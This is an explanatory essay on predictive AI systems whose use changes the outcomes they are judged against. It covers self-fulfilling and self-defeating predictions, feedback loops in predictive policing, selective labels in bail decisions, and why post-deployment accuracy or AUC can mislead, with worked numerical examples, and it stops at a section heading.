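# Did the Prediction Come True, or Was It Made True? Judging AI Systems Whose Outputs Change the Outcomes They Predict

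## How can a prediction come true because someone acted on it?

Predictive AI systems estimate how likely something is to happen to a particular person, such as a patient returning to hospital within a month, a student dropping out or a borrower defaulting. Hospitals, schools, courts, banks and welfare agencies use these estimates to decide whom to treat, visit, detain or refuse, often in order to change the predicted outcome. Months later, someone compares the predictions with what happened. If the two agree, the institution tends to conclude that the system works, which assumes that acting on the predictions did not affect the outcomes.

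Acting on a prediction can cause the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. This prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that its use makes the predicted outcome more likely. Acting on a prediction can also prevent the outcome, as when a model predicts that a patient will be back in hospital, the staff arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays at home. Such a prediction is called self-defeating because its use makes the predicted outcome less likely. Judged only by the outcomes, the bank's model was right and the hospital's was wrong.

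### One record, three worlds

Suppose a system flags 100 people as high risk so that an institution can act, and the institution acts on every flag. By the end of the year, 45 of the 100 have had the predicted outcome. At least three different sequences of events could have led to that number.

In the no-effect world, the same 45 people would have had the outcome if the institution had done nothing. In the self-fulfilling world, only 20 would have had it, and the action caused 25 more cases. In the self-defeating world, 70 would have had it, and the action prevented 25 of those cases.

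| World | Would have had the outcome without the action | Had it with the action | Difference the action made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-effect | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Self-fulfilling | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Self-defeating | 70 | 45 | −25 |

In all three worlds, the institution's files show 100 flags, 100 actions and 45 outcomes. Nobody can tell from the 45% hit rate which world the institution is in, because the files don't include the column that differs. More of the same data wouldn't help, since a million flags with 450,000 outcomes would leave the same three possibilities open.

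In the self-defeating world, the institution is running a successful programme, but it might well cancel it because more than half the flags seem to have been false alarms. In the self-fulfilling world, it is harming a quarter of the people it flags, and the same 45% of its predictions come true.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the missing column using two potential outcomes for each person. Y(0) is what happens to them without the intervention, and Y(1) is what happens with it. Each equals 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if they don't. "Intervention" here means whatever the institution does or withholds in response to the prediction, such as sending a nurse or refusing a loan.

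In the simplest version of the self-fulfilling world, 20 people have the outcome whether or not the institution acts, 25 have it only if the institution acts (Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 1), and 55 never have it. In the self-defeating world, 45 people have the outcome either way, 25 have it only if the institution does not act (Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0), and 30 never have it.

Only one of a person's two potential outcomes ever happens. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write the observed outcome as Y = Y(D), where D is the decision actually made. The outcome under the other decision is never observed and has to be estimated. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The 100-flag example is an extreme case because the institution acted on everyone it flagged, so it has records of Y(1), the outcome with action, for all 100 people and of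 Y(0), the outcome without it, for none.

The intervention effect is the average difference that acting makes across the people concerned, or the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). In the self-fulfilling world that is 0.45 − 0.20 = +0.25, and in the self-defeating world it is 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25. The average can hide opposite effects that cancel out. Suppose the action caused the outcome for ten people and prevented it for ten others. The total without the action would still be 45 and the average effect would still be zero, but ten of the system's 45 "hits" would be people whom the institution had harmed.

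### Scoring the same predictions twice

We need some people without flags in the example to compute the usual measures of a predictive system. Suppose the system also scored 100 others as low risk, the institution left them alone, and 10 of them had the outcome.

Post-deployment accuracy is how often predictions match recorded outcomes while the predictions are in use. If a flag counts as "yes" and no flag as "no", the system was right about 45 flagged people and 90 unflagged people, or 135 out of 200 (67.5%).

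Predictive validity is how well the predictions match the outcomes that would have occurred had nobody used them. The same count, done with the missing column, gives (20 + 90) / 200 = 55% in the self-fulfilling world and (70 + 90) / 200 = 80% in the self-defeating one. (Strictly, "had nobody used the prediction" and "without the intervention" are different conditions, since doctors treat some patients whether or not a model flags them. In the example nobody would have acted without a flag, so the two coincide.)

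Percentage correct is a crude measure. Answering "no" for all 200 people would match 145 of the recorded outcomes, which is more than the system matches. Evaluators therefore tend to report discrimination, usually as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would get 1. On the record, 55 people had the outcome and 145 did not, so there are 7,975 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without. In 4,050 of these pairs, only the person with the outcome was flagged, and in 3,375 both people had the same score. The AUC is therefore (4,050 + 3,375/2) / 7,975 = 0.72.

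A forecast is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so 30% of the people given a 30% risk should have the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats calibration as the indispensable test of a probabilistic forecast. If the system gave each flagged person a 45% risk and each of the others a 10% risk, it is perfectly calibrated on the recorded outcomes, since 45 of the 100 flagged people and 10 of the 100 others had the outcome.

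| Measure | On the record, in every world | Without the action: no-effect | Without the action: self-fulfilling | Without the action: self-defeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions correct | 67.5% | 67.5% | 55% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Outcomes among those given 45% | 45% | 45% | 20% | 70% |

So a good forecaster and a poor one can get the same score. In the self-fulfilling world, the system predicted more than twice the true risk for the people it flagged, and the institution's response then raised their risk to exactly the predicted figure.

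### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) named this problem and illustrated it with a parable. In 1932, a rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the longer queues alarm more depositors, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. He added that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

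In the notation above, Y(0) for the bank is survival and Y(1) is collapse. Merton can state Y(0) with confidence because the bank is an invented example. His real subject was racial discrimination, where he had to argue for Y(0). White trade unionists of the time kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers after the First World War took work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists cited this to justify the exclusion. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where Black workers had since been admitted to unions. This is the right kind of evidence because it shows what happened under the other action. It falls short of proof, since the unions that admitted Black workers may have differed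 from the rest in other ways.

Merton's definition is narrower than the one used here because it requires the prophecy to start out false. In the self-fulfilling world, 20 of the 45 hits would have happened anyway. Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote, where he described a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, the philosopher Kopec (2011) uses likelihood ratios to work out how much a correct prediction supports the theory behind it once people have heard the prediction. The ratio is the probability of the observed event if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio above 1 supports the theory. If announcing the prediction guarantees the event, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the event is no evidence for or against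 the theory.

Most announcements only shift the odds of an outcome, and how strongly the outcome then supports the theory behind the prediction depends on who reacts. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst has a theory that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 when the theory is true and 1/4 when it is false, so a win for X favours the theory by 3 to 1. If the analyst announces the prediction and B decides to vote for X as a result, X wins for certain when the theory is true and with probability 1/2 when it is false, so the ratio drops to 2 to 1. With other reactions, Kopec gets a ratio of 4, which makes the win better evidence for the theory than it was without the announcement, and a ratio of 3/4, which makes it evidence against the theory.

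Kopec concedes that these elections are highly unrealistic. But they show that influence doesn't always weaken the evidence, so an evaluator can't just apply a modest discount to every success. Without knowing how people responded, the evaluator doesn't know whether a success should count for more or less, or by how much.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

Merton's prophet was wrong to begin with, but economists also worried about forecasters who have the right theory and publish the result. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. Correcting the forecast for this reaction seems not to help, because people would react to the corrected forecast too, and to every correction after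 that.

Two papers answered him in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered prices. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, where voters may rally to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked whether a public prediction can change events and still come true.

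They looked for a forecast that would still be correct after people reacted to it. Suppose wheat growers plant more when they expect a high price, and the extra wheat pushes the price down, so that a forecast of P leads to an actual price of 120 − P/2. If the forecast is 100, the price will be 70. If the forecast is 70, the price will be 85. But if the forecast is 80, the price will be 120 − 40 = 80, so the forecast is correct even though it affected how much the growers planted. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of the reaction.

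A correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and the public's reaction is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument for this as a drawing exercise. The announced value runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom of a square, and the resulting value runs from 0 to 1 up the side. A dashed diagonal marks the points where the two are equal, which is where the forecast is correct. The public's reaction is a curve from the left edge to the right edge, and nobody can draw it without either touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, extends the conclusion to forecasts of several quantities at once.

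The philosopher Roger Buck misread the theorem early on, taking it to mean that a forecaster can succeed if the successive corrections settle down. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a tempting mistake. With the growers above, the corrections do settle towards 80: 100, 70, 85, 77.5, and so on. If the growers were three times as responsive, so that the price was 200 − 1.5P, a forecaster who started at 90 would get 65, then 102.5, then 46.25, with wider swings each time. But 80 would still be a correct forecast, because 200 − 1.5 × 80 = 80. The forecaster would have to find it by solving P = 200 − 1.5P instead of by repeated correction.

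Finding a forecast that stays correct after people react to it takes a lot of knowledge. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find the correct value even though it exists. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

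In a modern reply to the same question, Perdomo shows that an algorithm can efficiently learn well-calibrated predictions from the outcomes that follow its own forecasts, even if the reaction changes abruptly as the forecast changes, provided it can randomise its predictions. This result is very favourable on its own terms, but Perdomo also proves that such a predictor can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose each person's risk equals whatever probability the forecaster announces. Announcing 50% for everybody is then perfectly calibrated, since half of them have the outcome, but it doesn't help identify which half. Announcing 0% would have been just as well calibrated, and nobody would have had the outcome.

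The economists of 1954 considered a forecast correct if it matched the result after people had reacted to it, which is post-deployment accuracy. A forecast can be perfect in this sense and have no predictive validity. This was fine for their purposes, because they wanted to know whether public forecasting was possible and did not need to know whether a particular forecaster was any good.

The theorem also covers quantities such as prices and vote shares, which can change gradually. It does not cover a flag on one person, which is either a yes or a no. In the self-fulfilling world, 25 people have the outcome only if the institution acts. If the system flags one of them, the outcome follows, and if it doesn't, the outcome never happens. Either prediction comes true, so the system cannot be wrong about these people. In the self-defeating world, 25 people avoid the outcome only if the institution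 acts. A flag therefore prevents the outcome and the lack of a flag permits it, so either prediction fails and no system could be right about them.

### Why institutions that use AI are a special case

An institution that uses a predictive system also controls much of the process around it, whereas Merton's rumour-mongers did not run the bank and the wheat forecaster did not plant the wheat. According to Raji and colleagues, the institution controls which cases the system scores, where the line between high and low risk falls, what actions are available to the judge or nurse who sees the result, and what guidance they get on choosing between those actions. Often it also records the outcome. A school decides which students get extra advising, records who drops out, and may then use those records to judge whether the dropout model was accurate.

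Raji and colleagues criticize evaluations of these systems for relying on accuracy, which compares predictions with outcomes and leaves out the decisions in between. They consider the evidence that such systems improve people's lives slim or inconsistent. Accuracy can't supply that evidence, since it is the same in all three worlds.

Machine-learning researchers now study this problem as performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw from that work the point that one can predict well either by learning how things stand or by steering them towards the prediction. An institution with the power to detain, treat or refuse people can do either, and it can steer outcomes unintentionally. A clinical team that withdraws life-saving treatment because a model gave a patient little chance of survival is trying to act sensibly on the information it has. If the patient then dies, the hospital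 will record a correct prediction, even if the patient would have survived with treatment. To check such predictions, the hospital needs to know how similar patients fare when treatment continues. Once the team acts on every such prediction it sees, the hospital can no longer learn this unless it withholds the prediction from the team in some randomly chosen cases.

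## By what routes does a prediction change the result it is judged by?

The loan applicant defaulted and the patient stayed out of hospital because an institution acted on them. A prediction can also change its result without the institution acting on anyone, or change only what gets recorded. There are five routes in all. Each leaves a different trace in the data, and several can operate in a single system at once.

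### The institution's action changes the outcome

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that if a bank's higher interest rates cause extra defaults, its risk estimates turn out too low. Suppose its model gives a group of applicants a 20% risk of default, based on earlier borrowers who paid the ordinary rate, and 30% of them default at the higher rate. The extra defaults look like success to an evaluator who treats the prediction as a yes-or-no flag, because more of the flagged borrowers defaulted. But an evaluator who compares the predicted 20% with the observed 30% will conclude that the model underestimated the risk. The bank may then raise its estimates, and its interest rates with them.

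Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting each applicant's risk at a given interest rate. To do this, the bank needs records of similar applicants who paid different rates. If it has always set the rate strictly by the score, it has no such records.

Some schools give extra help to the students least likely to graduate, and sometimes this changes the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A dropout prediction that prompts such help can be self-defeating, like the hospital's prediction.

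This route tends to produce an abrupt change in outcomes at the score where the action starts. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. Students at 49% and 51% are nearly alike, so if those just below 50% graduate much more often than those just above it, the help is the likely reason. The school can see this change only if it kept the scores and recorded who got help.

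### The person learns of the prediction

Disclosure, which means showing a prediction to the person who decides or to the person it is about, can change the outcome without any action by the institution. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a crowd driving home from a concert. A navigation system predicts that a small country road will be fastest, and the drivers who see this take it. The forecast holds if there are a few dozen of them, but fails if there are a few thousand, because they jam the road.

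In this case the error grows with the number of drivers who see the forecast. An evaluator could compare evenings when many drivers saw it with evenings when few did. Comparing drivers who saw it with drivers who didn't on the same evening would miss the effect, because people who never opened the app are stuck in the same jam.

People can also change the facts that a prediction rests on without changing the outcome. If a model uses the number of books in a home to predict a pupil's success, a family that finds out can buy more books. The pupil's predicted success rises, though the pupil may be no better prepared. Bank customers can similarly change their payment patterns. This shows up in the data as a shift in the inputs soon after people learn about the model, followed by worse outcomes than before for the same inputs.

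Those cases are illustrations, but there is also experimental evidence that people respond to what a system appears to have inferred about them. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied online advertisements targeted by browsing history. In one experiment, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw an advertisement for an invented restaurant with "sophisticated" food. The researchers told some students that the advertisement reflected their browsing, others that it reflected demographics such as age and gender, and the rest nothing. Students in the browsing group were more likely to think that the advertisement implied sophisticated tastes and to say they would buy a discount coupon.

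All the students saw the same advertisement, so the supposed inference had no predictive validity, yet they still moved towards it. A stated intention to buy a coupon is weak evidence of changed behaviour, but in another experiment people who had received a targeted advertisement for a "green" product were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. The effect depended on plausibility, as advertisements for outdoor products had no influence on people with no interest in the outdoors.

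### The prediction changes where the institution looks

Police officers discover crimes in the places they patrol. If a force sends its patrols where it has recorded the most crime, most new discoveries will come from those places too. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn model from probability theory to work out the consequences.

They imagine one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each day has three steps:

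1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back. Red sends the officer to A, and black sends the officer to B.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.
3. If the officer discovers nothing, leave the urn as it is.

The chance that an officer visits A therefore equals A's share of past recorded crime. The assumptions, which are generous to the police, are that an officer who visits a district discovers crime at its true rate and that patrols don't change that rate.

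Suppose the two districts have equal crime, so that a visit to either has a 50% chance of turning something up. The urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, perhaps because of an old habit of patrolling A. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of going to A | District visited | Crime discovered | Record afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | Yes | 7, 4 |
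| 2 | 64% | A | No | 7, 4 |
| 3 | 64% | B | Yes | 7, 5 |
| 4 | 58% | A | Yes | 8, 5 |
| 5 | 62% | A | Yes | 9, 5 |

On day 6, the chance of going to A is 64%. Averaged over many possible runs, A's share stays at 60%, because A gets 60% of the visits and so supplies 60% of the new records. In a single run, the share fluctuates and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final value is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers of balls. For six and four, the distribution has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Collecting data for longer doesn't bring A's share to the correct 50%, but choosing the district by a fair coin each day would.

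If the true rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. The drift is easier to see in an example that uses average numbers and has 1,000 patrols a round instead of a single officer. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, and both start with 100 crimes on record. B has two-thirds of the crime, so by the paper's definition of effective policing it should get about 667 patrols.

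| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Discovered in A | Discovered in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 114 |
| 3 | 380 | 620 | 38 | 124 |
| 4 | 345 | 655 | 35 | 131 |
| 5 | 318 | 682 | 32 | 136 |
| 11 | 230 | 770 | 23 | 154 |

The number of patrols in B passes the right level in round 5 and keeps rising, reaching 900 by about round 65. It keeps rising because each patrol in B finds more, and those finds bring more patrols.

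Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to the district with more crime, even if the difference is as small as 11% against 10%, as in their example. But the shift can be very slow. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, the same averaging gives B 60% of patrols only when the two districts have about 14,000 recorded crimes combined, and 75% only after more than 20 million. The shift is faster if the system uses only recent records, because each new discovery is then a larger part of the total.

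Recorded crime follows patrols, which becomes clear when discoveries are divided by the number of patrols. In round 11, B has nearly seven times as many discoveries as A, but only twice as many per patrol. An evaluator who checked the forecasts only against recorded crime would be satisfied, because the system predicted most of the crime in B and the police recorded most of it there. If the system keeps only a count of crimes, nobody can calculate the rate per patrol from its records.

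The proposed correction changes the data and leaves the prediction software alone. Whenever an officer discovers a crime, the force discards the record with a probability equal to that district's share of patrols. Suppose two districts with equal crime get 90 and 10 visits, and officers discover a crime on half of their visits, which gives 45 records in one district and 5 in the other. Discarding 90% of the 45 and 10% of the 5 leaves an average of 4.5 in each. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people from groups they have oversampled. In the larger example, this rule raises the number of patrols sent to B from 500 to 545, 571, 588 and so on, approaching 667 without passing it.

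Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they come from both districts, wherever officers patrol. Crimes in District A are therefore recorded even on days when nobody patrols it, so its share of the record can't fall to zero. But officers discover crimes only where they patrol, and those discoveries still shift the record towards B.

The rates are again 10% and 20%, and reports and discoveries have equal weight. If x is A's share of visits, an average day adds 0.05x + 0.05 to A's record and 0.1(1 − x) + 0.1 to B's, where the x terms are discoveries and the constants are reports. The record settles when A's share of the additions equals x, at x = 0.27. B ends up with 73% of the visits instead of 100%, but the right figure is 67%. If reports have only a tenth of the total weight, B ends up with 91%. With these unequal rates, the police could get the right answer without a correction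 only if they ignored their own discoveries. Ensign and colleagues apply the discarding rule only to discoveries, since reports don't depend on patrols.

Other simulations used data from Oakland, California. The two regions with the most past incidents had 609 and 379 on record, and estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to those daily rates would put 56.7% of officers in the first region. The uncorrected urn model, which counted only incidents that patrols discovered, eventually sent all officers there. The corrected model settled close to 56.7%. Predictions from PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, varied widely from one run to the next. Filtering its inputs in the same way kept its predictions around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy.

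The proof and simulations strongly support the claim that the loop follows from the procedure and doesn't require prejudiced officers. The case for the correction is weaker because it relies on officers discovering crime, and residents reporting it, at rates that track the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and say the correction might fail in that case.

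### The decision hides the outcome

A judge who releases a defendant before trial finds out whether that person comes back to court, but never finds out about a defendant who is detained, because someone in jail can't miss a court date. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the term "selective labels" for data like these, in which the decision determines whether anybody observes the outcome. Judges make millions of these decisions a year (Kleinberg et al., 2018, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*), so the gap in the data is large.

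A court that evaluates a risk score for missed court dates has to decide how to count detained defendants. If it counts them as people who didn't miss court, every flag that led to detention becomes a false alarm. If it leaves them out, nobody checks those flags, so when judges detain everyone the system flags, no flag can be shown to be wrong.

The outcomes that remain are a skewed sample, often in ways not recorded in the files. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. Half have family in the courtroom and a 10% risk of missing their court date, and the other half are alone and have a 50% risk. The judge sees who has family there and releases only those defendants. Ten of the 100 fail to appear, so a model trained on the court's records gives this type of file a 10% risk. An evaluator who tests the model on more defendants released by the same judge will find it perfectly calibrated.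 But if the court then relies on the model and releases everyone with this type of file, 30% will fail to appear.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem. Users want to know how risky a person is, but the model estimates how risky a person is given that a human expert has already judged them safe enough to let through. The problem is worse when the judge has information that the algorithm lacks, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). In the example above, no amount of data on released defendants would reveal the 50% risk, because the judge never released anyone who had it.

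The same problem arises whenever a decision prevents anyone from observing the predicted outcome. A lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital that withdraws life-saving treatment doesn't learn whether the patient would have survived with it. In the data, outcomes are missing mostly for the people whom the system rated as risky. These gaps also make it harder to test whether an AI system would decide better than people do, because the test data come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

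### The prediction changes the judgement that it is checked against

A missed court date needs no interpretation, but an evaluator checking whether a system was right about someone's anxiety or motivation has to ask the person or rely on an assessor. Kim argues in *Mental AI* (2026) that these answers stop being independent evidence once the system's conclusion has influenced how people deal with the person.

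In Kim's example, a system infers from someone's language that they are anxious. It then describes their ambiguous experiences as anxiety, recommends avoiding things, and asks follow-up questions in the same terms. Later, the person's own account matches the original prediction more closely. This could mean that the system was right all along, that the person has become more anxious, or that they feel as they always did but have learned to call it anxiety.

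Kim calls this problem post-deployment criterion endogeneity. The criterion is the measurement that stands in for the truth, and it is endogenous if the prediction helped to produce it. Kim contrasts external criteria, such as loan repayment or body temperature, with reflexive ones, such as self-reported anxiety. A bank can cause a default, but whether a payment arrived doesn't depend on whether the borrower accepts the bank's opinion of them. A person's report of anxiety, however, depends partly on whether they accept being described as anxious. Kim also separates a person's mental state from how they interpret it, how they express it and how institutions treat them, since any one of these can change without the others changing. An inference can't change any of them if it stays hidden and nobody acts on it.

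Kim's argument is conceptual and presents no new data, but it makes the testable prediction that a system's inferences will agree more closely with later self-reports from people exposed to its responses than with independent measurements. Kim accepts that the central claim would fail if the self-reports and the independent measurements supported the same conclusions about validity.

A much older experiment comes close to that test. Recommender systems predict how a user will rate something, such as a film, and the prediction is judged against the user's own rating. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) showed users predictions as they rated items and found that their ratings tended to move towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. This is Kim's mechanism in a low-stakes setting, with opinions about products in place of judgements about one's own mind.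 The advertising experiments are also relevant, because the researchers found that the implied labels changed how the students saw themselves.

The best evidence for assessors comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. Another 50 people first did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did it with the network, answering for each group of faces before seeing the network's answer. Their rate rose to 56.3% overall and 61.4% in the last block of trials.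 They answered first, so they can't have been copying the network's answers and had instead picked up its bias.

A comparison group that saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. So an assessor who works with an AI system may come to agree with it because they have learned something true from it or because they have picked up its mistakes.

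These participants were judging photographs and dots, not patients, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts. The experiments in *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022) are closer to a clinical assessment, since people who saw an AI's estimate of someone else's emotions shifted their own impression of that person to match. Neither study followed a real diagnosis, but they give good reason to accept Kim's rule, from the shorter essay *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, that a clinician who has already received the model's classification can't independently check it. A hospital could look for this influence by having some clinicians assess patients without seeing the score, then checking whether they agree with it less often than clinicians who saw it.

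People may also behave differently because they expect an automated assessment. Kim cites a job interview experiment in which applicants who expected an algorithm to evaluate them gave shorter answers and used less deception to impress than those who expected a human evaluator. The system's evidence therefore changes before it makes any prediction.

### Changes in the world and changes in the record

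Higher interest rates and published traffic forecasts change what happens, and an independent observer could confirm the extra default or the jam. In the urn model, by contrast, years of skewed patrols change only the number of crimes recorded, not how common crime is. Detention likewise does not change how the defendant would have behaved if released, but it prevents the court from finding out.

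Influence on self-reports and assessments can change the world, the record, or both. The user in Kim's example may have become more anxious, adopted the word "anxious", or done both, and their answer to "are you anxious?" on a questionnaire will not distinguish these cases.

A prediction often changes both the outcome and the data recorded about it. Extra patrols in B may deter some crime but uncover more of what remains, so the true crime rate falls while the recorded rate rises. Detaining a defendant prevents a missed court date, but it also leaves no record of whether the defendant would have appeared if released.

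Better measurement helps with some of these problems. A survey of crime victims can reach districts that officers rarely visit, and an assessor who hasn't seen the score can interview the patient. But even a perfect record of defaults wouldn't show how many borrowers would have repaid at the ordinary interest rate, and no survey can establish whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Answering that question requires evidence from comparable defendants whom some judge released.

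## What does accuracy measured after deployment show?

Few institutions have comparable cases that they handled the other way, but most have two accuracy figures for a model, one from tests on old records before they adopted it and one from the period since. The institution in the 100-flag example had only the later figure, which was the same in all three worlds. Comparing the two figures seems more informative, and many institutions do it as a safety check. They take steady accuracy to mean that the model still works and a drop to mean that something has gone wrong.

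van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out what this comparison can show in a case simple enough to solve completely. They found that the AUC can rise because a model is harming patients, and fall because it is helping them.

### A harmful model with a rising AUC

In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because of the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats only the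 patients who didn't benefit from it.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the AUC. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, six-month survival with a fast tumour falls to 20%.

| Per 100 patients | Radiotherapy for everyone | Radiotherapy for slow tumours only |
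|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours: survived / died | 30 / 20 | 30 / 20 |
| Fast tumours: survived / died | 20 / 30 | 10 / 40 |
| Total survivors | 50 | 40 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of sensitivity (here, the share of survivors who had the higher score) and specificity (the share of those who died who had the lower score). The average was 0.60 under the old policy (30/50 and 30/50) and is 0.71 under the new one (30/40 and 40/60). Ten more patients in every hundred die under the new policy, and the model looks better because all ten had the lower score.

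If nobody had used the model, everyone would still be getting radiotherapy, so its predictive validity is the 0.60 measured before deployment. The 0.11 increase after deployment comes from deaths that using the model caused.

Doctors do use prognoses to decide whom to treat aggressively. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Whether the score does harm depends on whether the treatment would have worked for those patients, which can't be determined from the score's accuracy. *From algorithms to action* (2022), an earlier paper with a similar tumour example, explains that a prognostic model describes how patients fare under the old treatment policy, so its accuracy is little evidence of how they would fare under a new one.

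### A helpful model with a falling AUC

Suppose a hospital gives nobody a preventive drug. A model divides the patients into two equal groups, one with a 40% risk of a heart attack and one with a 10% risk. The hospital starts giving the drug to the high-risk group, which halves that group's heart attack rate to 20%. Across both groups, heart attacks fall from 25 to 15 per 100 patients.

Before the change, 20 of the 25 patients who had heart attacks were in the high-risk group, and 45 of the 75 who had none were in the low-risk group, for an AUC of 0.70. Afterwards the figures are 10 of 15 and 45 of 85, and the AUC is 0.60. The model ranks patients by their risk without the drug exactly as well as it did before, so its predictive validity is still 0.70. The drug has made the two groups more alike, and the recorded outcomes now give the model less to distinguish. (*Measuring Model Performance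 in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) offers a correction for cases where a randomised trial left some patients untreated.)

The usual monitoring rules would get both examples wrong. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) defines degradation as a drop in a measure such as the AUC to more than a set margin below its value in the validation data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes one-sided statistical tests against the pre-deployment baseline. With a margin of 0.05 and enough patients, either rule would raise an alarm about the heart attack model, and the hospital might withdraw a model that prevents ten heart attacks per hundred patients. The cancer model would raise no alarm, because both rules detect only a fall, and its AUC would be higher if it did more harm. If survival with an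 untreated fast tumour were 10% instead of 20%, the AUC would be 0.77.

These rules are reasonable for a model that nobody acts on, where a falling AUC often means something is wrong. Once people act on the predictions, someone has to decide what the monitoring should detect. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared six monitoring procedures in simulations, each combining one of three criteria with one of two data sources, and found that the choice of procedure mattered.

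### Why the AUC moves

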